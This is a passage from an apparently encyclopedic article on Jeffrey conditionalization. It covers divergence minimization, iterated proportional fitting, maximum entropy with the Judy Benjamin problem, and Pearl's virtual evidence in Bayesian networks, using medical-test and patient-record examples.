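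Another option is to choose the distribution closest to the old one among those that meet the targets. Diaconis and Zabell call this mechanical updating, because the person doesn't consult any new opinions of their own beyond the targets. Sherry May derived Jeffrey's rule this way in 1976, as Wagner notes in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013). Peter Williams also took this approach in 1980, and much of the mathematics came from Csiszár.

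The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. It is the sum of Q log(Q/P) over all outcomes, where P is the old distribution and Q the new one. For a single partition, we can write Q of each outcome as Q(Eᵢ) times its conditional probability given Eᵢ, and do the same for P. The logarithm of the product then splits the divergence into two parts:

D(Q, P) = Σᵢ Q(Eᵢ) log [Q(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ)] + Σᵢ Q(Eᵢ)Dᵢ.

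Here Dᵢ is the divergence between the new and old distributions conditional on Eᵢ. The targets fix the first sum. The second sum can't be negative, because Kullback-Leibler divergences can't be negative, and it is zero only if the conditional distributions are unchanged for every Eᵢ with a positive target. This condition is rigidity, so Jeffrey's rule gives the unique minimum.

For Jeffrey's cloth, the part of the divergence fixed by the targets is about .444. Also raising the chance of selling a green cloth from .4 to .5 would add .014. But the theorem doesn't show that keeping the chance at .4 is right, since the closest distribution would be the same even if the candle had revealed a stain.

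Diaconis and Zabell prove similar results for two other measures. Jeffrey's rule is also the only update that minimizes the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. It minimizes the variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, but other updates can do so too. The probability of green rises by .40, and the variation distance depends only on that increase as long as neither "green and sold" nor "green and unsold" becomes less likely. The distance is therefore .40 whether the chance of selling a green cloth stays at .4 or rises to .5. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) describes the same contrast for a rule that raises a proposition's probability to a fixed threshold. Kullback-Leibler divergence singles out that rule, but absolute differences are too coarse to do so.

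Theorem 6.1 covers all these measures. An f-divergence is the sum of P f(Q/P), where f is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. Taking f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Within each Eᵢ, the targets fix the average of Q/P, weighted by the old conditional probabilities. The average of a convex function's values is never less than its value at the average, so the divergence is smallest when Q/P is constant within each Eᵢ, as it is under Jeffrey's rule. If f is strictly convex, this is the only minimum. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) concerns a different quantity, the divergence from observed data.

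### Repeating the updates until both targets hold

With two partitions, someone can apply Jeffrey's rule to each in turn, repeating until both sets of targets hold. Statisticians call this iterated proportional fitting. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan introduced it in 1940 to adjust tables of counts to known row and column totals, as Rüschendorf (1995) recounts in *Convergence of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure*.

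In the example of failure, starting with F left the probability of F at .436 after one round. It rises to .464 after a second round and .4665 after a third. The whole table approaches the distribution that the other order reached in one round, which gives "E and F" a probability of 1/6.

Csiszár's geometry explains why. Let S be any distribution that meets both sets of targets, and suppose an update on one partition leads from R to Q. The ratio Q/R is constant on each member, and S and Q give each member the same probability. It follows that

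D(S, R) = D(S, Q) + D(Q, R).

This resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with divergence in the role of squared distance. Each update reduces the divergence of S from the current distribution by exactly the size of the step. The steps can't add up to more than the initial divergence, so they must shrink towards zero. Csiszár proved that, with finitely many outcomes, the limit is the distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original among those that meet the targets, provided that at least one of them has finite divergence. C. T. Ireland and Solomon Kullback had published a proof in 1968, but *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (2016) describes it as incomplete. After Csiszár, Rüschendorf extended the convergence result to continuous distributions.

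If the targets are inconsistent, the procedure doesn't converge. Gietl and Reffel (2012) proved that it then has at most two limits, one for the updates on each partition. With defendant a excluded, the probabilities of b, c and d approach .8, .2 and 0 after updates on handedness, and .3, .7 and 0 after updates on sex.

The same method works for any finite list of events, even if they overlap, since each event and its negation form a partition.

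### Different measures give different answers

The choice of distance measure matters when there are two partitions, though it hardly matters when there is one. Diaconis and Zabell start with four equally likely combinations and set a target probability of 1/3 for both E and F. The table gives their two solutions and, for comparison, the one that minimises the Hellinger distance.

| Measure minimised | E and F | E only | F only | Neither |
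|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Variation distance | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Hellinger distance | .122 | .212 | .212 | .455 |

The variation distance from the starting point is 7/36 for the top row and 1/6 for the middle row. The Kullback-Leibler divergences are .113 and .121, respectively. Each solution is therefore closer by its own measure, the top row by Kullback-Leibler divergence and the middle row by variation distance.

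One reason to prefer the top row, which doesn't depend on a measure, is that E and F were independent at the start and only that row keeps them independent. Two Jeffrey updates also give the top row, in either order. More generally, when every combination has a positive probability and the targets are positive and consistent, the Kullback-Leibler solution multiplies each old probability by one weight for E and one for F. A person would therefore reach this solution from two pieces of evidence that each satisfied rigidity on its own partition. Someone who judges that a single experience also changed the association between E and F doesn't have this reason to accept it.

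Based on this example, Diaconis and Zabell advise "considerable caution" about any claim that maximum entropy is the only correct way to revise probabilities. The entropy of a distribution, the sum of −Q log Q, measures how spread out the distribution is. If all outcomes are equally likely at first, minimising Kullback-Leibler divergence is the same as maximising entropy, and writers often use "maximum entropy" for both.

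### Maximum entropy as a general rule

Williams defended the general rule of minimising divergence in *Bayesian Conditionalisation and the Principle of Minimum Information* (1980). The rule gives strict conditioning when the constraint is that E is certain, and Jeffrey's rule when the constraints are target probabilities on a partition. It is attractive because it also gives an answer for other kinds of constraint, where neither of those rules applies. Theorem 6.1 weakens the argument that the general rule is right because it includes these two as special cases, since minimising any strictly convex f-divergence also gives both.

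Supporters have therefore looked for axioms that single out the Kullback-Leibler divergence. John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed a well-known set in 1980, but Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that Alfréd Rényi's family of measures satisfies them equally well. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) explains this objection and starts from the principle that a method should give the same answer to equivalent versions of a problem. For example, information about how many people are on each floor of a building should not affect how each floor's total is divided among its rooms. This is rigidity again, and it narrows the choice only to the f-divergences. Trésor and colleagues need two further requirements to reach Kullback-Leibler, so anyone who uses the result to defend maximum entropy must defend those as well.

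The best-known counterexample is Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem of 1981. Judy, a soldier, is lost in a region that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half contains a headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks the four areas equally likely. She then learns by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. Minimising Kullback-Leibler divergence raises her probability of being in Blue territory from .5 to .533, although the message seems to give no evidence about which territory she is in.

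The rise follows from the formula for splitting the divergence. The message changes the probabilities conditional on Red, which adds Q(Red) × .131 to the divergence. Lowering the probability of Red makes this term smaller. A rise occurs for any odds except even ones.

A defender can reply that the rise approaches the result of strict conditioning. As the odds grow, the message comes closer to excluding Red's second company area, and strict conditioning on that exclusion raises Blue's probability to 2/3. But the right answer also depends on what else headquarters might have said. Grove and Halpern's *Probability Update* (2013) constructs a larger space that includes the possible messages, and conditioning in that space leaves Blue's probability at .5.

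Haim Gaifman and Anubav Vasudevan made a related criticism in *Deceptive Updating and Minimal Information Methods* (2012). Before the radio message, Judy can work out that whatever odds it gives, the method will either raise the probability of Blue or leave it unchanged. If she trusts the method, she should already have raised it. Gaifman and Vasudevan call such a method deceptive, and they show that minimising divergence is deceptive whenever the constraint is a new conditional probability and the old distribution gives every outcome a positive probability. Their argument doesn't require Judy to have probabilities for the possible messages, so rejecting the larger space doesn't answer it. Jeffrey's rule on a single partition avoids the problem, because raising the probability of E moves other probabilities in the opposite direction from lowering it.

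Exchanging P and Q in the divergence also avoids the rise in Blue's probability. The sum of P log(P/Q) weights the change within Red by the old probability of Red, so lowering Red's new probability does not reduce that part of the divergence, and Blue stays at .5. On a single partition, this version still gives Jeffrey's rule. It has a similar advantage when someone learns only that A is at least as likely as B. If A, B and neither have probabilities of .1, .4 and .5, the exchanged version gives .25, .25 and .5, while the usual one gives .22, .22 and .56. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) uses the property that such information leaves probabilities outside A and B unchanged to help characterise a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but shows that further axioms are needed.

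Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, do not use distances, partly because different rules seem to need different distances. They require new beliefs to fit what the person learned and to keep any conditional probability that this information does not restrict, in a sense they define. These two principles yield strict conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and a rule for learning conditional probabilities, as Judy does.

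Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, compare Jeffrey's rule and minimum relative entropy with conditioning in a space that includes the possible reports. Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer provided that, within each member of the partition, the report is equally likely whichever outcome is true. Where Jeffrey's rule doesn't apply, minimum relative entropy has no comparable condition. Even in problems much simpler than Judy's, it matches conditioning in the larger space only in essentially trivial cases.

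## Entering uncertain evidence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows leading to it. Multiplying the entries from all the tables gives the joint distribution. Standard software can calculate the probabilities of some variables from the exact values of others, but an uncertain observation does not supply an exact value. Pearl solved this problem in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) with virtual evidence, which he also called "intangible".

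### Pearl's extra node

Koski and Noble's *Introduction to Bayesian Networks* illustrates the method with a burglar alarm. The probability of a burglary on any given day is .0001. The alarm goes off with probability .95 if there is a burglary and never otherwise, so the network has an arrow from "burglary" to "alarm". A neighbour phones the owner to say that she may have heard the alarm.

The owner adds a child node to "alarm" for the phone call, including anything about it that influenced him but that he could not describe. He judges the call four times as probable if the alarm went off as if it did not. He enters any two probabilities in that ratio, such as .8 and .2 or .4 and .1, then treats the call as certain and conditions on it. The probability of a burglary rises to about .000385.

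Only the ratio matters, as with Field's weights, so the owner doesn't have to estimate how probable such a call was beforehand.

The new node's only parent is "alarm", so the call is independent of the rest of the network given the state of the alarm. Conditioning on the call therefore leaves all probabilities given that state unchanged. This is the rigidity condition, so Pearl's method requires the same check as Jeffrey's rule.

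### Converting between the two inputs

By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each member of a partition is proportional to its old probability times its likelihood. To convert target probabilities into likelihoods, we reverse this and divide each target by the old probability:

L₁ : L₂ : … = Q(E₁)/P(E₁) : Q(E₂)/P(E₂) : …

For Jeffrey's cloth, the likelihoods for green, blue and violet are .70/.30, .25/.30 and .05/.40. Their ratio is 56 : 20 : 3, the same as for Field's weights. Chan and Darwiche analysed both methods together in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (2003). Peng, Zhang and Pan, in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (2010), credit them with showing that the converted evidence gives exactly the result of Jeffrey's rule.

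Koski and Noble therefore call Pearl's update a re-expression of Jeffrey's. Pearl compared the two methods in his 1988 book and returned to the subject in a 1990 chapter. In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2023) cite the book for the point that either method can do the other's calculation.

The person entering the evidence has to answer a different question under each method. Jeffrey's input describes the effect of the evidence on beliefs, while Pearl's describes only its strength. Chan and Darwiche draw this distinction, which is much the same as Field's, in a passage quoted by Jacobs (2019) in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*. Goldszmidt and Pearl called the two kinds of input "all things considered" and "nothing else considered", respectively.

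### What a misreading costs

Jacobs uses a test for a disease that affects 1% of people to show how much the choice matters. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Someone reads the result in the dark and is "80% sure" that it was positive.

A definite positive result would give a disease probability of 15.4%, and a definite negative one 0.1%. If "80% sure" means that the probability of a positive result should become .8, Jeffrey's rule gives a disease probability of .8 × 15.4% + .2 × 0.1%, or about 12.3%. If it means that the evidence has a likelihood of .8 given a positive result and .2 given a negative one, the disease probability is only 3.1%.

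| Stated confidence in a positive result | Disease probability if read as a target | Disease probability if read as a likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

If a confidence of 50% is entered as a likelihood, the glimpse was uninformative and the disease probability stays at 1%. The same 50% is strong evidence when entered as the target probability of a positive result, because only 5.85% of all tests are positive.

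For the same reason, a target of .8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 64 to 1. A nurse who misreads one strip in five, whichever result it shows, gives a ratio of only 4 to 1. To be 80% sure after allowing for the rarity of positive results, the nurse could misread at most about one strip in 65.

Checking the observed variable's probability after the update can catch a mistake. With a ratio of 4 to 1, the probability that the test was positive rises only to about 20%, so someone who is 80% sure it was positive, all things considered, will see that the result is wrong.

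The wording of the burglar alarm example is ambiguous in the same way. In Koski and Noble's version, the owner decides it is four times more likely that the neighbour heard the alarm than that she was mistaken. Read literally, this gives the alarm a target probability of .8. Since only burglaries set it off, the probability of a burglary would then be .80, about 2,000 times Koski and Noble's answer.

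Writers also use the term "soft evidence" in different ways. Peng and colleagues use it for target probabilities, whereas Koski and Noble use it for an outside intervention that removes the arrows from a variable's parents. For example, if a prankster rigged the alarm to go off with probability .8 whether or not there was a burglary, the probability of a burglary would stay at .0001.

### Choosing a reading

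Chan and Darwiche also asked what is the most an update can change a belief. Before rescaling, the update multiplies the probability of any proposition by at most the largest likelihood, and that of its negation by at least the smallest. The odds on the proposition can therefore change by at most a factor of the largest likelihood divided by the smallest. If that ratio is 4 to 1, the odds on the disease cannot rise above 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%, so a result of 12.3% must have come from a different input.

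Jacobs proposes that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting beliefs and Pearl's for improving them, but concedes that the distinction remains vague. His clearest case of correction is a system of software agents, designed by Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel, in which one agent must replace its probabilities for a shared variable with another's. The designers decided that the second agent's probabilities take precedence, so the first agent's update must produce those values.

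Munk and colleagues recommend Jeffrey's rule when the uncertain evidence is stated as a distribution for the observed quantity, and virtual evidence when it is stated as how well each value would explain the evidence. In their example, a ball takes .5 seconds to fall, "plus or minus .05". This could describe a distribution for the true time or the error of a stopwatch that showed .5. They suspect that physicists often use virtual evidence where Jeffrey's rule would be appropriate.

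They also prove that targets can be inconsistent with a model, because learning cannot, on average, increase the variance of a quantity. If a model predicts the falling time with a standard deviation of .03 seconds, reports that always leave a standard deviation of .05 cannot be its updated opinions. This is a useful check for instruments. The form of a person's statement is a less reliable guide, because "80% sure" looks like a target even when the speaker has ignored how rare positive results are. It is safer to ask whether the speaker took that into account.

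### Individuals and populations

Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, suggest asking whether the data concern one individual or a population. In their example, 5% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of people who have it and negative for 95% of people who don't. Three tests give two positive results and one negative.

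If one person took all three tests and the tests' errors were independent, multiplying the likelihoods gives a disease probability of 64%. Jeffrey's rule with a target of 2/3 for "positive" gives 33%, the average of the probabilities that the three results would give separately, so it suits three people who took one test each. Entering 2/3 and 1/3 as the likelihoods of a single uncertain result gives 9%. With 2,000 positive results and 1,000 negative ones, the 64% rises to nearly 100% and the other two figures do not change.

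Specialists do not agree on how to treat such data. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, sent about a hundred colleagues a similar question about a very ordinary situation, without saying whether all the tests were on the same person. Only 17 replied. Several of them used Pearl's method to update the disease probability, and none used Jeffrey's.

Suppose we apply Jeffrey's rule to a population, then use the updated disease probability and the test's unchanged error rates to predict how many results will be positive. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from this prediction is never greater than it was before the update. Jacobs was the first to prove this, and *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, by Carlos Pinzón and Catuscia Palamidessi, gives a shorter proof.

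The proof treats the rule as one round of the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard method for estimating from incomplete data. For each test result, we calculate the probability that the person was ill, then average these probabilities to get the new estimate of the disease rate. A round never makes the observed data less probable, and the rise in their average log probability equals the fall in the divergence.

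In the example, the predicted share of positive results rises from 9% to 33%, while the observed share is 67%. The divergence falls from .98 to .24. Repeating the update on the same data raises the disease rate to 61%, then 69%, and eventually about 73%, where the prediction matches the data.

This result concerns closeness to the data, while the minimum-change theorem concerns closeness to the old distribution. A single update may not remove the divergence entirely. Neither theorem supports treating "80% sure" as a target probability when the speaker meant a likelihood.

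### Several uncertain findings

Virtual findings are easy to combine because each has its own node, every likelihood ratio stays fixed, and conditioning on all the nodes gives the same result in any order. Target probabilities converted into likelihoods are harder to combine, because each conversion depends on the network's probabilities at the time.

Peng and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network in which B and C have a common parent. B has probability .44 and C has .45, and their targets are .7 and .3. Entering the likelihood ratio for either target alone produces that target, but entering both ratios gives .712 for B and .279 for C. Recalculating the second ratio after the first update gives .710 and .300, which still misses the target for B.

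Their remedy is iterated proportional fitting, with each step entered as virtual evidence. Both targets hold after four rounds, and the final ratio for B is 1 to .354, compared with 1 to .337 from the first conversion. They also claim that the result minimises the variation distance from the original distribution. Diaconis and Zabell's example with two targets of 1/3 is a counterexample, since another distribution that meets the targets is closer by that measure.

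Peng and colleagues tested two versions of the procedure. One updates the whole network at every step, while the other first fits the joint distribution of the observed variables and then enters the result once. The first version was faster with eight findings in a network of 15 variables, taking 0.71 seconds against 15.34, but slower with four findings in a network of 240 variables, taking 103 seconds against about three.

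### Reading patients' notes

A recent medical system uses virtual evidence to combine a Bayesian network with neural text classifiers. Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, tested it on simulated records of patients with respiratory complaints. The Bayesian network relates symptoms to diagnoses, underlying conditions and treatment. For each symptom, a classifier reads the doctor's note and estimates the probability that the patient has that symptom. The system enters an estimate of .8 as likelihoods of .8 and .2. If the symptom has a probability of .3 based on the rest of the record, the combined probability is .63.

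The researchers also added a "consistency node", which weights the classifier's and the network's predictions by how often each was correct in the training data. The table gives results for the two hardest symptoms after training on 8,000 records. Average precision measures how well a method ranks patients with the symptom above those without it. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

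| Measure | Classifier alone | With virtual evidence | With consistency node too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, average precision | .861 | .883 | .874 |
| Pain, Brier score | .0383 | .0385 | .0377 |
| Fever, average precision | .939 | .956 | .952 |
| Fever, Brier score | .0984 | .0986 | .0941 |

Virtual evidence improved the ranking, but the probabilities became more accurate only with the consistency node. With just 100 training records, adding virtual evidence worsened both the ranking and the accuracy for both symptoms, partly because the Bayesian network also had too little data.

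A misreading of the input may explain some of this. A classifier trained on symptom labels estimates the probability of a symptom given the note, which already reflects how common the symptom is. Entering that estimate as a likelihood counts the base rate twice. If a fifth of patients had the symptom (an invented figure), an estimate of .8 should be entered as a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the combined probability would be .87 instead of .63.

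### Deceptive light as a second parent

A virtual node whose only parent is the jelly bean's colour fails in deceptive light, just as the partition "red" and "not red" did. The solution is to add a variable for the light and make it a second parent of the node.

The node then needs a likelihood for each combination of colour and light, and we can use the weights given earlier for the finer partition. The results for the bean are the same as before, but the network also gives the probability of red light, which the look raises from .10 to .32.

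The network also handles a second bean correctly. If the second bean also looks red and its node has the same light as a parent, the probability of red light becomes .66, and the probability that the first bean is red falls from .63 to .42. If the two nodes had only the beans' colours as parents, the first bean's probability would have stayed at .63. A shared parent also answers Garber's objection about repeated glimpses, because it can represent an error that affects every glimpse.

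Adding conditions requires more judgements. One parent with two values requires one ratio, two such parents require three, and ten would require 1,023 unless some simplifying pattern holds. Each added condition also needs a prior probability.

### Whether this is still strict conditioning

Pearl's method conditions on an event known with certainty, so it can seem to vindicate strict conditioning. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues that Jeffrey's rule is a special case of strict conditioning if people may add new propositions to those they have opinions about. His argument extends Theorem 2.1 and covers every finite partition, but it holds only approximately for infinite partitions.

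Like Lange, Gyenis concludes that Jeffrey updates that don't commute come from different experiences. In his example, Alice lowers her probability of rain from 2/3 to 1/2, while Bob, who has already updated on something else, lowers his from 3/4 to 1/2. Their Bayes factors are 1/2 and 1/3.

*The Value of Uncertain Evidence* uses virtual evidence to keep the evidence uncertain in the original space, describing it with likelihood ratios. It rejects an approach that recasts the evidence as certain in a larger space.

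Gyenis's view faces the difficulty that Diaconis and Zabell raised with the Shakespeare recording. Someone who had never considered an experience beforehand had no prior probability for it, and so no likelihoods as usually defined. Treating conditional probabilities as basic, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes did, avoids the problem of definition. But if the person chooses the likelihoods only after the experience, their earlier opinions don't restrict the choice, and they can pick likelihood ratios that produce any positive probabilities on the partition, exactly as they can with Jeffrey's rule.

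Whether entering virtual evidence is strict conditioning therefore seems to depend on whether the likelihoods were available before the observation. If records show that a nurse misreads one strip in five, the likelihoods were available before the nurse looked, and using them is strict conditioning. A listener who decides after hearing a voice that it favours Gielgud by 9 to 1 has made the same kind of judgement that Jeffrey's rule requires, expressed as a ratio.
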